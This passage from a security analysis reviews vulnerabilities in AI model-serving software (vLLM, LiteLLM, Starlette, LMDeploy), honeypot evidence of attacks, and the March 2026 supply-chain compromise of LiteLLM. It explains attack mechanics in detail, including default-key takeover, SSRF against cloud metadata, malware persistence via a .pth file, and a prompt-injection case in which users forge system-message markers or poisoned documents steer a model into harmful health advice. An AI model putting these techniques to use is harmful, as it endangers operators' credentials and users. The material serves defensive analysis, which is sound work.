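Variant analysis also works within one program. After Starlette's developers began checking the Host value, a natural next step was to look for other text from the client in the rebuilt URL. The path was also included, and it caused CVE-2026-54282. GitLab scores that flaw at only 3.7 and lists it as fixed in Starlette 1.3.0.

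vLLM's developers might have avoided some of their incomplete fixes this way. According to Aizen's *incomplete CVE-2026-22778 fix leaks PIL repr addresses via the Anthropic API router*, they applied the function that removes memory addresses at four places in the OpenAI-compatible code. They could also have written a rule that flags any endpoint returning an error message without that function. If they had run it on every proposed change, it would probably have caught the new Anthropic-compatible endpoints six days later.

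### Four hours on each of 25 projects

The Ada Logics review, which Alpha-Omega funded and OSTIF supported, shows how little security work many AI projects were doing in late 2024 and early 2025. It covered 25 projects, including Ray, Ollama, llama.cpp and Hugging Face's Transformers and safetensors, but not vLLM. Korczynski and Korczynski chose the projects mainly for their popularity. Many will have improved since.

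| What the reviewers found | Projects (of 25) |
|---|---|
| No security static analysis | 19 |
| Dependencies with known flaws | 20 |
| 100 or more vulnerable dependencies | 5 |
| No security policy | 16 |
| A tool that proposes dependency updates | 11 |
| Two independent approvals for every change | 0 |

(Static analysis means examining code without running it, as Semgrep and CodeQL do. A security policy tells researchers how to report a flaw privately.)

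The dependency figures partly overstate the danger, because in a few projects most of the vulnerable packages were in example code that users were unlikely to deploy. The lack of security policies is harder to excuse, since a policy takes very little time to write. Researchers who can't find a private contact may report a flaw publicly or not at all.

The reviewers spent four hours reading each project's code, or 100 hours in total, and found ten flaws specific to AI. One application joined several messages into one text, with markers to show where each began and ended. It didn't remove these markers from users' messages, so a user could write the marker that ended their own message, followed by the one that began a system message, which has higher privileges.

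The application let people upload documents and ask a model about them. The reviewers also showed that a malicious document could make the model give harmful health advice or ignore other documents. This finding is harder to classify because they couldn't trace it to any particular line of code, and they acknowledge that no available mechanism prevents such attacks. The danger to users is real, but a developer who received this report would have had no obvious way to fix the problem.

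Ten findings in 100 hours suggest that obvious mistakes were common. An auditor with four hours would be much less likely to find a flaw like BadHost, because they would have to study the project's libraries as well as its own code.

### Fuzzers, bounties and AI

Ada Logics also set up continuous fuzzing for one of the 25 projects, which is written in a language that doesn't prevent memory errors. The fuzzers found nearly 50 bugs, at least ten of them relevant to security. Fuzzing suits this kind of code because memory errors often crash the program, and a tool can easily detect a crash. BadHost doesn't crash the server, which returns status 200 and an ordinary reply, so a fuzzer would detect the flaw only if someone had specified which requests the server should refuse.

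Bug bounties rely on outsiders to look for flaws in return for money or credit. On huntr, researchers received $1,500 each for three vLLM pickle flaws in December 2024. By April 2026, huntr listed a reward of $0 for vLLM flaws at every level of severity, but reports were still arriving. These are the outcomes of the 21 dated between January and March:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Not applicable | 12 |
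| Duplicate | 4 |
| Spam | 2 |
| Closed by the reporter | 1 |
| Pending | 1 |
| CVE | 1 |

Only one report in 21 had led to a CVE, but some of the rejected reports may have been right. In February, huntr marked as "not applicable" a report that clients could set sampling values to infinity or NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation). A later vLLM advisory, CVE-2026-54235, covered a very similar fault, in which a client could set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to NaN or infinity, and the value reached the GPU code. From their titles, the two reports look like the same mistake, though they may differ in some important detail.

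AI models can now do much of the searching for flaws. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in their work on the gateway LiteLLM. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic first released its Claude Mythos Preview model to a limited group of companies and open-source developers so that they could secure important systems before similar models became widely available. Anthropic expects defenders to benefit most in the long run, but warns that attackers could have the advantage at first.

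*BadHost CVE-2026-48710* notes that Mythos found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities through Project Glasswing but not this one. It attributes this to the flaw spanning three layers (the ASGI server, Starlette and the middleware), each of which behaves correctly by itself. This is only partly true, because the HTTP standard requires servers to reject an invalid Host header and uvicorn didn't. The page also gives no evidence that anyone had asked Mythos to examine these programs together. An AI agent can read the code of several projects and run them in combination, much as X41's expert did, so this one miss is weak evidence about what AI can find. Models have also improved since then.

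### Counting vLLM's advisories

On 4 November 2026, Corgea's page for vLLM showed exactly 100 advisories, which is probably the most it displays. Many were repeats. Corgea often lists a flaw once with a title and again with only its number, and some entries have "Duplicate Advisory" in their titles. Without the repeats, 71 CVEs remain:

| Severity | CVEs |
|---|---|
| High or critical | 18 |
| Medium or low | 38 |
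| No score yet | 15 |

Duplicates can look like real flaws in a simple count. GitLab's *GHSA-6qc9-v4r8-22xg* (2025) is a duplicate that applies to no version of vLLM but still has a score of 6.5.

Of the 71 CVEs, 69 have numbers from 2026. The year's total is higher, because the list omits earlier ones such as CVE-2026-22778, the memory address leak. The pace seems to have risen in the autumn. CVE numbers run roughly in order, although organisations can reserve them in advance, and 27 of the 69 are above 105,000. The LMCache flaw that JFrog disclosed on 7 October is CVE-2026-105192, so most of those 27 probably date from around October. A year earlier, three advisories made a busy day for vLLM, and the visible part of its *Security Advisories* included three from 7 October 2025.

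Some of these records originate outside vLLM's security team. OSV's *CVE-2026-9540* (2026), for example, links to an entry in the vulnerability database VulDB and to a public issue. The count can therefore rise because outside organisations assign CVEs more readily, even if the code has not changed.

More advisories don't necessarily mean worse code, because the date when a flaw is found is a poor guide to when it was introduced. The key check had been vulnerable since version 0.3.0, long before anyone reported it, and counts towards 2026 only because X41 looked that year. Other flaws were new. The batch runner's unprotected download function first appeared in version 0.16.0, and the code that read whole audio uploads into memory first appeared in 0.22.0. vLLM's developers are adding code quickly and repeating some old mistakes.

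Of the 25 projects in the Ada Logics review, 13 had received CVEs in the previous two years. The reviewers looked for signs of earlier security work on the other 12 and found none. A server may have no CVEs because nobody has examined it, so their absence isn't a good reason to choose it over vLLM.

Closer scrutiny probably explains most of the increase in vLLM advisories, since people began using audits, fuzzers and AI tools on the project all within about a year. Incomplete fixes are better evidence than the increase of a problem in how the developers work. At least four of the 71 advisory titles describe gaps in earlier fixes, and those flaws would not have needed separate advisories if the first fix had corrected every copy of the mistake.

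### The 221 truncations

In April 2026, the article *I Found 221 Bugs in vLLM* described 221 places where the C++ and GPU code copied a 64-bit size into a 32-bit variable. The author had reported them to vLLM, but the report was closed without a fix. HackerNoon's *Researcher Discovers 221 Bugs in vLLM Stemming From Single Root Cause* repeated the number and said the bugs needed immediate attention from teams that rely on vLLM.

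The 32-bit variables in question can hold numbers up to 2,147,483,647. A larger size loses its highest digits in the copy, an error called integer truncation. The damage depends on where the program uses the shortened number:

| Memory reserved for | Data written for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The shortened size | The full size | The program overwrites other data |
| The full size | The shortened size | Old data stays in the unfilled part |

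The article warns that a malicious GGUF model file could trigger an overflow. In June, vLLM's developers published CVE-2026-53923, which also involves truncated sizes in the GGUF code but could cause a leak instead. The advisory does not show whether this flaw came from the same report.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3403* (2026) gives the example of a table with 65,536 rows and 65,536 columns, which has 4,294,967,296 entries. vLLM would reserve memory for the whole table but fill none of it, because the lowest 32 bits of the entry count are all zero.

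The advisory attributes the flaw to a single variable, `k`, and proposes changing its type. But `k` explains the flaw in only one of the four functions listed. The other three truncate a different variable, `col`, so changing `k` alone wouldn't fix them, though the actual patch may do more than the advisory describes. These three would be much harder to exploit, because `col` holds a single dimension, which would have to exceed two billion by itself.

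It is also unclear how an attacker would obtain the leaked data. The attacker would publish the malicious model, but the leftover data would end up in calculations on someone else's server and would have to be recovered from the model's answers. Public severity scores reflect this uncertainty. NVD's *CVE-2026-53923* (2026) lists a score of 5.3 from GitHub, which assumes a small loss of confidentiality, while CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-53923* (2026) gives 7.5.

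The 221 items are places to check, and most of them may be harmless. Proving that one is a vulnerability requires showing that an attacker controls the size, that the size can get large enough, and that the result does damage. It was therefore reasonable to reject the claim of 221 separate vulnerabilities. But closing the report without fixing the GGUF code looks like a mistake, because that code needed a security fix about two months later.

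The author also asked MITRE to add this type of error to CWE, its catalogue of software weaknesses. The catalogue already has a close match in CWE-681, incorrect conversion between numeric types, and GitHub filed CVE-2026-53923 under that entry.

### The work that each report creates

Researchers can now produce reports faster than maintainers can check them. An automated search might generate a report with 221 entries in a few minutes, but a developer could need days to go through it. Woeste describes the speed of AI disclosures as a burden on maintainers who already had too little support.

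Some automated reports are correct, so ignoring them would be risky, but a third party can do part of the checking first. For example, OSTIF verifies and discloses flaws found through AIxCC, a two-year competition in which the US defence research agency DARPA had teams build AI systems for security work. In mid-2026, OSTIF was preparing a policy on how its own auditors use AI.

The most useful reports include a demonstration the maintainers can run, an explanation of which attackers can reach the flaw, and a proposed fix with a test. AI tools can help with all of these and with finding the flaw. vLLM's maintainer asked for this kind of help in 2025, before the audit began, and the number of advisories since then has made the need more urgent.

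## How exposed running servers are and how fast they are attacked

Security companies scan the internet to estimate how many servers running flawed code are publicly reachable. To learn whether and how such servers are attacked, they run honeypots, which are decoy servers that record what visitors send. Code audits can find the flaws but can't provide this information. Much of the recent evidence concerns the gateway LiteLLM.

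### Wiz's scan of LiteLLM gateways

*Off Guard* (Shriki and Cohen, 2026) reports that Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that 9.6%, or about 295, either accepted the default master key, `sk-1234`, or required no key at all. The master key gives its holder full control of the gateway. LiteLLM used to treat every visitor as an administrator if the operator hadn't set up authentication, but its developers have since changed this.

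This test shows more than a count of open ports would, because a program that answers on an open port may still check every key properly. A stranger could have taken control of the 295 gateways, though the scan doesn't show that anyone had.

Some of the 295 may have been honeypots. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes honeypots that imitated LiteLLM, some of which accepted `sk-1234`. Wiz can exclude its own honeypots, but another company's looks much like a real gateway whose operator kept the default key. If 50 of the 3,074 were honeypots and all 50 accepted the default key, the true share would be 245 out of 3,024, or 8.1%.

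The scan also missed every gateway on an internal network. Shriki and Cohen write that LiteLLM is present in about a third of the cloud environments in Wiz's data, so the public gateways are probably a small part of the total. Operators may be less careful with gateways behind a firewall, so the share with a default key or no key could be higher there.

The figure can't be applied to other servers either. vLLM has no default key, and a scanner that was refused `/v1/models` without a key would count the server as protected even though `/invocations` might be open. Ollama comes without authentication, as Wiz notes, so anyone can use nearly every Ollama server that answers a scan, unless a proxy checks credentials. But many of those servers may be personal computers running public models, with much less to steal than a company's gateway.

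### From the gateway to the cloud account

LiteLLM can connect models to tools such as databases and code repositories through a standard called MCP (Model Context Protocol). Its MCP endpoint had a separate key check that accepted two kinds of credential: LiteLLM's own keys, and tokens from services such as GitHub, which LiteLLM forwards to the service. The code first tried the credential as a LiteLLM key. In simplified form, it worked like this:

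```python
try:
    user = check_litellm_key(token)
except KeyRefused:
    user = User()     # assume the token is for another service
```

The last line ran for any refused token, even one the client had made up, and LiteLLM then treated the empty `User` as a logged-in user. A one-character token was enough to open a session. This flaw is CVE-2026-59822, and eSecurity Planet lists 1.84.0 as the first fixed version.

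What the stranger could do next depended on which tools were available. LiteLLM has a setting that makes a tool available to every user, and its documentation recommends this for low-risk tools such as calendars and internal knowledge bases. The flaw opened these tools to anyone who could connect to the gateway, including knowledge bases that may well have been low-risk when only employees could search them.

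The other flaw, CVE-2026-59821, is in LiteLLM's custom guardrails, which check prompts or replies, for example to block credit card numbers. An administrator can write a guardrail in Python, and LiteLLM runs the code on the server. Shriki and Cohen found a way to use this code to run commands as root, the account with full control of the system. An attacker would first need an administrator's key on a well-configured gateway, but anyone already had administrator rights on the 295 gateways in the scan.

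Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes an earlier guardrail flaw, CVE-2026-40217, which became public on 10 April 2026. Attackers began targeting Zenity's decoys within days. According to Agile Brand Guide's *Zenity Labs Reveals How Attackers are Weaponizing Enterprise AI Infrastructure*, the decoys recorded hundreds of attempts over six weeks, some with complete code for escaping the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain a guardrail. Zenity also saw a coordinated campaign against CVE-2026-35029, a flaw in a LiteLLM administration endpoint that the developers have since fixed.

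Shriki and Cohen describe another attack route that has no CVE and no fix. LiteLLM lets an administrator create an endpoint that forwards requests to any address, without checking where that address leads. Someone with a stolen or default master key could use this to obtain the machine's cloud credentials.

Those credentials are the main reason to attack a gateway. The simplest abuse is LLMjacking, using someone else's paid access to models. A gateway may hold keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Azure and Google at once, and these work from any computer until their owner revokes them. An attacker can use a stolen GPU only while they have access to the machine, and a gateway that only forwards requests may not have a GPU. Cloud credentials can be worth more than model keys or GPU time because they may also give access to the company's stored files, databases and other servers, depending on the permissions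 the operator gave the gateway.

### Attacks on LiteLLM

An MCP tool can be a program that the gateway starts on its own machine. LiteLLM had two endpoints for testing such a tool before saving it, and both ran whatever start command the client sent (CVE-2026-42271). Anyone with a valid key could use them, including an ordinary employee. The Hacker News (2026) reports that version 1.83.7 restricted both endpoints to administrators.

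Attackers used this flaw on Wiz's decoys to install a cryptocurrency miner. Their command downloaded the miner, started it and deleted the files, leaving it running in memory with little on disk to find. The command then replied as a real tool would, and LiteLLM reported a successful test. Some attackers also searched the memory of the running Python process for the master key. In the same sessions, they asked the model behind the gateway for its name, which would help them decide whether to steal the provider's key, use the model at the operator's expense or move on.

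Wiz says its decoys recorded attacks on CVE-2026-59822 as well, but the example it published is weak evidence. That example is a request with a one-character token to `/v1/models`, an ordinary model endpoint, whereas Shriki and Cohen describe the flaw as being in the separate check for the MCP endpoint. The sender may have been looking for gateways that accept any token. On 2 September, the US agency CISA listed the flaw as exploited, which is better evidence that someone had used it.

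Decoys contain nothing of value, so they show what attackers try but not what attackers gain from a real company. Microsoft (2026) investigated a LiteLLM gateway that attackers had broken into. The attackers read the environment variables of the gateway's process and picked out entries containing words such as "token" and "password". One entry held the address and login for the gateway's database, which they used to copy tables that can contain providers' keys and the keys the gateway had issued to its users. They also added their own SSH key so that they could log in again later.

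The same attackers prepared the machine for mining and removed other miners' scheduled tasks. Their software could run on ordinary processors, so they could make money from a gateway that had no GPU.

In another of Microsoft's cases, attackers broke into RAGFlow, a program that answers questions using a company's documents. Microsoft saw no miner there, but the attackers had changed RAGFlow's code to send them every provider key entered in the settings. Entering replacement keys in RAGFlow before removing the added code would have given the attackers those keys too.

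### Whether attackers used the Host header flaw

Attackers needed a valid key to exploit CVE-2026-42271 alone, but combining it with BadHost, the Host header flaw in Starlette, could remove that requirement. Horizon3.ai's *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710* (2026) reports that the company's researchers combined the two flaws on 1 June and ran commands on a LiteLLM gateway without a key. This proof of concept doesn't show that any attacker had done the same.

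CISA listed CVE-2026-42271 as exploited a week later. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) reproduces the entry, which describes an attacker with a key and doesn't mention BadHost. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* found no confirmation at the time that attackers were using both flaws. Wiz's later report repeats outside researchers' claim that the ransomware group Qilin was using both, but doesn't say whether the attackers on Wiz's own decoys did. Some of those decoys accepted the key `sk-1234`, so the attackers may not have needed BadHost.

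Microsoft's case is the best evidence of an attack that used both flaws. Microsoft has high confidence that the attackers came in through the exposed gateway, but says only that their activity was consistent with the use of both. The evidence it describes consists mostly of programs that the gateway process started, and it would look the same if the attackers had used a stolen or default key. A logged request with a malformed Host header would be much stronger proof.

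A week after Microsoft's report, CISA listed BadHost itself as exploited. LiteLLM is the most likely target because researchers had already published the combination of its flaw with BadHost. Attackers probably chained the two flaws, but the public evidence doesn't prove it for any particular break-in.

The evidence linking Qilin to the LiteLLM flaw is weaker. CybelAngel's *Top 7 Things to Know About the LiteLLM CVE-2026-42271 Exploit* says that CISA's listing makes this link, but CIRCL's copy of the entry gives ransomware use as "Unknown". CISA listed a flaw in Check Point's VPN products at the same time. *U.S. CISA adds BerriAI LiteLLM and Check Point Security Gateway flaws* (Paganini, 2026) reports that investigators had linked at least one attack exploiting the Check Point flaw to a Qilin affiliate, with medium confidence. CybelAngel may have confused the two entries.

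### The attack on LMDeploy

LMDeploy's image loader would fetch any web address that a client sent, including internal ones (CVE-2026-33626). Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) describes an attack on a decoy that the company had set up soon after the flaw appeared in GitHub's main advisory database. The first request arrived at 03:35 UTC on 22 April, 12 hours and 31 minutes after that advisory. The visitor sent ten requests in about eight minutes:

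| Time (UTC) | Request | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 03:35 | Fetch an "image" from the cloud metadata address | Obtain cloud credentials |
| 03:37 | Fetch one from port 6379 on the server itself | Look for Redis, a data store |
| 03:41 | Fetch one from an outside site that logs visits | Confirm that the server makes the request |
| 03:41 | Three ordinary requests, one for the server's list of endpoints | Find other ways in |
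| 03:42 | Call an endpoint that disconnects two machines | Test whether a stranger can interrupt the service |
| 03:43 | Fetch from three more ports on the server | Look for databases and administration pages |

It is uncertain what the attacker would have gained from the first request on a real server. Sysdig says that LMDeploy passed what it fetched to the model, but the metadata address returns text, which an image decoder would normally reject. The attacker might have learned only that the address responded. The request would also have worked only with the older version of Amazon's metadata service, because the newer one requires a token that an image download can't obtain.

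No public exploit code existed at the time, and Sysdig concludes that the attacker built the attack from the advisory, perhaps with the help of a language model. The advisory identified the file, the parameter and the missing check. But this flaw hardly needs exploit code, since the attacker only has to replace the image address in an ordinary chat request. Someone who routinely tests vision servers for this mistake could have sent the same first request without reading the advisory. However, the attacker used the names of two models that LMDeploy serves, which makes Sysdig's explanation more likely.

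LMDeploy had 7,798 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity, and Sysdig puts vLLM and Ollama at about ten times as many. Operators therefore can't count on attackers overlooking a less popular server.

### Measuring the time from disclosure to attack

LMDeploy's developers had published the flaw in their own repository on 18 April, three days before it reached GitHub's main database. Sysdig measures from the later date because notices in individual repositories are hard to search for. That is a fair way to measure how quickly attackers react to a widely visible warning, but an attacker watching the repository could have started three days earlier. Sysdig set up its decoy only after the second notice, so it couldn't have recorded any earlier attack.

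Other reports measure between different start and end points, so the gaps vary. One date in this table comes from MITRE's *LiteLLM* (2026), the official record for CVE-2026-59822.

| Flaw | From | To | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMDeploy, CVE-2026-33626 | Advisory in GitHub's main database | First request to Sysdig's decoy | 12.5 hours |
| The same flaw | Advisory in LMDeploy's repository | The same request | 3.5 days |
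| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42208 | Flaw becomes public | Attacks begin | Within 36 hours |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42271 | Disclosure, 20 April | CISA's listing, 8 June | 49 days |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-59822 | CVE record, 8 July | CISA's listing, 2 September | 56 days |
| Starlette, CVE-2026-48710 | Patch, 21 May | CISA's listing, 2 September | 104 days |

(CVE-2026-42208 is an SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker's text become part of a database command.)

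The last three gaps are upper limits. CISA lists a flaw once it has evidence of an attack, so the first attack came earlier, possibly by weeks. CybelAngel describes about 50 days as the time from disclosure to active exploitation of CVE-2026-42271, but it counts to the date of the CISA listing. An operator who assumed they had 50 days to patch could be far too late.

The short gaps are also selective because security companies publish reports about decoys that were attacked quickly, and rarely about those that nobody visits for a month. Wiz, Sysdig, Zenity and Horizon3.ai also sell products that detect or test for such attacks, so they benefit when the danger looks urgent. This doesn't make their measurements wrong, and Sysdig published both advisory dates, so readers can calculate the longer gap. But the 12.5-hour figure comes from one flaw and one decoy, so it shouldn't be read as an average.

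Totals of attack attempts are even harder to interpret. Zenity recorded nearly 10,000 across its decoys, but a single automated script can send thousands of requests. The LMDeploy visitor could count as one attack or ten, depending on whether the company counts sessions or requests. Without the number of separate attackers, readers can't tell from such a total how likely a given server is to be attacked.

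## How malicious package releases reach serving systems

When an attacker gets malicious code into a LiteLLM release, operators run it themselves, even on build machines that outsiders can't reach over the network. The attacker therefore doesn't need to find a flaw or an exposed gateway.

Operators usually fix accidental flaws by upgrading to a new release, but upgrading promptly can also install a malicious one. Even after they uninstall the malicious release, the attacker still has any passwords it sent.

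Most malware on PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages, arrives in new packages, often with names similar to those of popular packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a more dangerous method, in which attackers add malicious code to a package that many people already use, as they did to LiteLLM on 24 March 2026.

### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The attack began with Trivy, a scanner from Aqua Security that looks for known flaws in software. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces how a group called TeamPCP used credentials stolen from each project to get into others:

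| Date in March 2026 | What the attackers compromised |
|---|---|
| 19 | Trivy and two components that run it on GitHub's build service |
| 20 | 47 JavaScript packages, through a worm that spread with stolen publishing tokens |
| 22 | Aqua Security's internal GitHub account, where they renamed 44 repositories |
| 23 | Two build components and two editor extensions from the security company Checkmarx |
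| 24 | LiteLLM |
| 27 | Telnyx, a Python package for phone services |

On the first day, the attackers published a malicious Trivy 0.69.4. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of `trivy-action`, one of the two build components, to malicious code. A tag is a label that a project's owner can move to different code, so even builds that specified an older version could receive the malicious one. A build that identified the code by its commit hash would have been safe, because the hash is calculated from the code's contents.

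LiteLLM's developers ran the scanner Trivy in the build system that tests each change and publishes releases. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) gives three reasons why this exposed their credentials. The build installed Trivy without a pinned version. All its steps shared one environment on the build service CircleCI, so the scanner could read secrets meant for the release step. Those secrets included long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and container registries. Changing any one of these would probably have prevented the theft or made the stolen token useless.

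According to the security company Integrity360, the attackers used the PyPI token to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and 1.82.8 at 10:52. They uploaded both directly to PyPI, which doesn't require a package to match its public source code. LiteLLM's developers found no malicious code in the main branch of their public repository, so reviewing every change there would not have revealed the attack.

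### What the packages did

Both versions contained the same malware, which searched the machine for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables. OSV's *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026) adds that it tried to obtain temporary credentials from the cloud metadata service and secrets from Amazon's secret store. The malware encrypted the data it collected so that only the attackers could read it, then sent it to a domain whose name resembled LiteLLM's. A victim who had recorded the network traffic could see that data had left but not what it contained.

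The malware also installed a background service called "System Telemetry Service", which regularly checked another server for more code to run. Uninstalling LiteLLM did not remove this service. If the malware found a usable Kubernetes credential, it could create privileged pods (pods are the units in which Kubernetes runs containers). Through these pods, one infected package could give the attackers control of other machines in the cluster.

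In 1.82.7, the malware was in `proxy_server.py`, part of the gateway, and ran when a program loaded that file. Version 1.82.8 also had a startup file, `litellm_init.pth`. Python reads all files ending in `.pth` in its package folder whenever it starts. They normally list extra folders in which to look for code, but they can also contain instructions:

```
# a harmless example
/opt/company/modules
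import example_setup
```

The second line adds a folder to the search path. Python treats the third as code because it begins with `import`, so it loads and runs `example_setup`. Some development tools use this feature to adjust Python before any other program runs. In 1.82.8, it made the malware run whenever any Python program started in the same environment, even one unrelated to LiteLLM. Since pip is a Python program, running it again would also trigger the malware.

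Published descriptions differ on when the malware ran. According to PyPI, it ran on installation, but according to OSV, it ran when a program imported any part of the package. Datadog's account is the most useful because it separates the two versions. The malware almost certainly ran on a machine that has 1.82.8, but it may not have run on one that has 1.82.7.

The startup file also had a bug. It launched the malware in a new Python process, which read the same startup file and launched another, until the machine ran out of resources. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) says the company was first to report the attack to PyPI. Integrity360 writes that FutureSearch's researchers discovered it at 11:48 UTC after the runaway processes crashed a system. Without the bug, the attackers might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

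The attackers then tried to suppress the warning by flooding the GitHub discussion with bots and closing it from a hijacked account. Proulx (2026), of Boost Security, found that they also defaced 15 of the organisation's repositories and made 70 private ones public.

### Forty minutes or three hours

Sources differ on how long the malicious versions were available to download. The end times for LiteLLM and PyPI in this table are based on the assumption that both measured from the first upload at 10:39 UTC.

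| Source | Available until | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) | About 11:19 | About 40 minutes |
| PyPI | About 13:11 | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* | About 13:38 | About 3 hours |

All three count until PyPI quarantined the package, which stopped further downloads. PyPI received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, so it can't have responded to that report within 40 minutes. The number of downloads also rules out the shorter time. PyPI recorded more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions and estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute:

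```
40 minutes              40 × 1,700 = 68,000 installs
2 hours 32 minutes     152 × 1,700 = 258,400 installs
```

Even if every installation had fetched a malicious version, 40 minutes would have been too short to reach 119,000 downloads. Over the longer period PyPI reports, that number is about 46% of the expected total. PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installations had no pinned version and took the newest.

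PyPI's figure is the most reliable because its staff carried out the quarantine. Snyk's end time is approximate, which may explain the remaining half hour.

In its notice, LiteLLM tells users to check everything from 10:39 to 16:00, by which time the packages had been deleted. But the user-contributed scripts on the same page search only from 08:00 to 12:44 by default. An operator who runs them on old build logs would miss a build that started at 12:50, about 20 minutes before the quarantine.

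### Who escaped

The attack did not affect people who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, because its build pinned exact dependency versions and did not use the compromised PyPI packages. It also did not affect customers of LiteLLM's hosted service, people who installed from the GitHub source, or those who already had version 1.82.6 or earlier and didn't upgrade that day.

Others received the malicious version without installing LiteLLM directly. Some agent frameworks and other AI tools have LiteLLM as a transitive dependency, so installing one of them could also install the newest version of LiteLLM.

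Users of the Docker image avoided the malicious release partly by luck. The build environment that leaked the PyPI token also held credentials for publishing container images, so the attackers may well have been able to replace the image too.

### How much damage it did

As with Starlette's download figures, many of the 119,000 downloads were probably repeat downloads by automated builds. Mirrors and security scanners also fetch copies that nobody runs. However, a company can download a package once and install it on hundreds of machines from its own cache.

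In August, the security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack had affected more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 build pipelines, the automated systems that test and package software. *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies* (paddo, 2026) reports that CloudSEK based its estimate on stolen data that the attackers had left publicly accessible. The organisations named in reports include NVIDIA, Samsung and Cisco.

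These figures are less certain than some headlines suggest. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) notes that CloudSEK itself calls them reconstructed exposure that needs independent verification. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, writes that the releases "may have exposed" credentials. An organisation may appear in the data because it ran the malware or only because it used LiteLLM somewhere.

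The number of pipelines is also more than three times the number of downloads. Caching could account for some of the gap, but the data may also include victims of other attacks in the campaign. When the malicious Trivy components couldn't send stolen data directly, they could upload it to a public repository in the victim's GitHub account. The data that researchers later found in public could therefore include data from Trivy users who never installed LiteLLM.

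The best evidence of harm to a particular company comes from Mercor, which supplies experts to train AI models. CurrentStack's *When the LLM Gateway Is Compromised* (2026) links to a TechCrunch report that Mercor said it had suffered a cyberattack connected to LiteLLM. Mercor had little reason to invent this, although it may not know exactly how the attackers got in.

The link to Telnyx is also well supported, because Datadog found that the malware in both packages encrypted stolen data with the same public key. Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP, according to Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*.

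### torchtriton and Ultralytics

Attackers had reached machine-learning software through PyPI before. In December 2022, an attacker targeted the nightly test version of PyTorch, which needed a package called `torchtriton` that PyTorch's developers kept on their own server. Nobody had registered that name on PyPI, so the attacker registered it and uploaded a malicious package. pip checked both places and installed the attacker's copy. This technique, called dependency confusion, required no stolen password. The package collected SSH keys and other files from Linux machines over about five days. PyTorch's developers then renamed their package and registered the new name on PyPI. The attack did not affect the stable version of PyTorch.

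The attack on Ultralytics, a popular library for recognising objects in images, was closer to the LiteLLM case. In December 2024, an attacker proposed a change from a branch whose name contained a command. The project's build system on GitHub ran the command, which let the attacker tamper with files that the release process later used. That process then published two releases containing a cryptocurrency miner. A few days later, the attacker published two more using an old PyPI token that the developers had not revoked.

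### What trusted publishing proves

Anyone who has a traditional PyPI token can upload a release from any computer until the owner revokes the token. With trusted publishing, the project's owner instead tells PyPI which repository and which automated workflow may publish. When that workflow runs, the build service gives it a signed statement of its identity. PyPI checks the statement and issues a short-lived token.

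Trusted publishing proves that an upload came from the registered workflow, but not that the workflow built harmless code. Ultralytics already used trusted publishing when its workflow built the first two malicious releases.

Trusted publishing would probably have stopped the March attack on LiteLLM as it happened, because the build environment would have held no long-lived PyPI token to steal. The developers would also have needed to do three other things:

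- **Move the release step.** PyPI lists four services that support trusted publishing, and CircleCI is not among them.
- **Revoke the old token.** Setting up trusted publishing doesn't cancel existing tokens, which is how the second pair of Ultralytics releases got through.
- **Separate the scanner from the release.** If Trivy had still run in the same job, the malware could have requested a short-lived token and used it immediately.

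A stricter setup can also require a person to approve each release. PyPI recommends this, and it would have blocked malware that had a short-lived token but no access to an approver's account.

LiteLLM and Telnyx both adopted trusted publishing after the attacks.

### What attestations prove

An attestation is a signed record of where a file came from. In simplified form, it contains something like this:

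```
file           example-1.2.0.whl
SHA-256        9f2c...
published by   the workflow release.yml in example/example
```

Anyone can check that the signature is valid, the hash matches the downloaded file and the workflow is the expected one. If someone changes the file or publishes it from elsewhere, one of these checks fails.

The attackers who uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 with a stolen token could not have attached a valid attestation from LiteLLM's release workflow. However, LiteLLM had not yet adopted the system that provides them, so a release without one would not have looked unusual. If all earlier releases had had attestations, a careful user could have noticed that this one was missing, and an installer set to require them would have refused the package.

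PyPI describes attestations as a signal to users, so they help only if somebody checks them. Operators whose systems automatically install the newest version are among the least likely to check. Attestations would probably have shortened the March attack by drawing attention to it earlier, but without automatic checks they would not have prevented most of the downloads.

### The second attack on LiteLLM

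After March, LiteLLM's developers rebuilt their release process. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists trusted publishing, isolated build steps, a separate repository for releases and signed Docker images. On 21 October 2026, the new process published a malicious release, LiteLLM 1.107.0.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the release to a mistake on 27 May, when a developer put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal tool that ran coding agents. The developers noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. GitHub had issued the token after the owner passed two-factor authentication, so the attacker didn't have to pass it.

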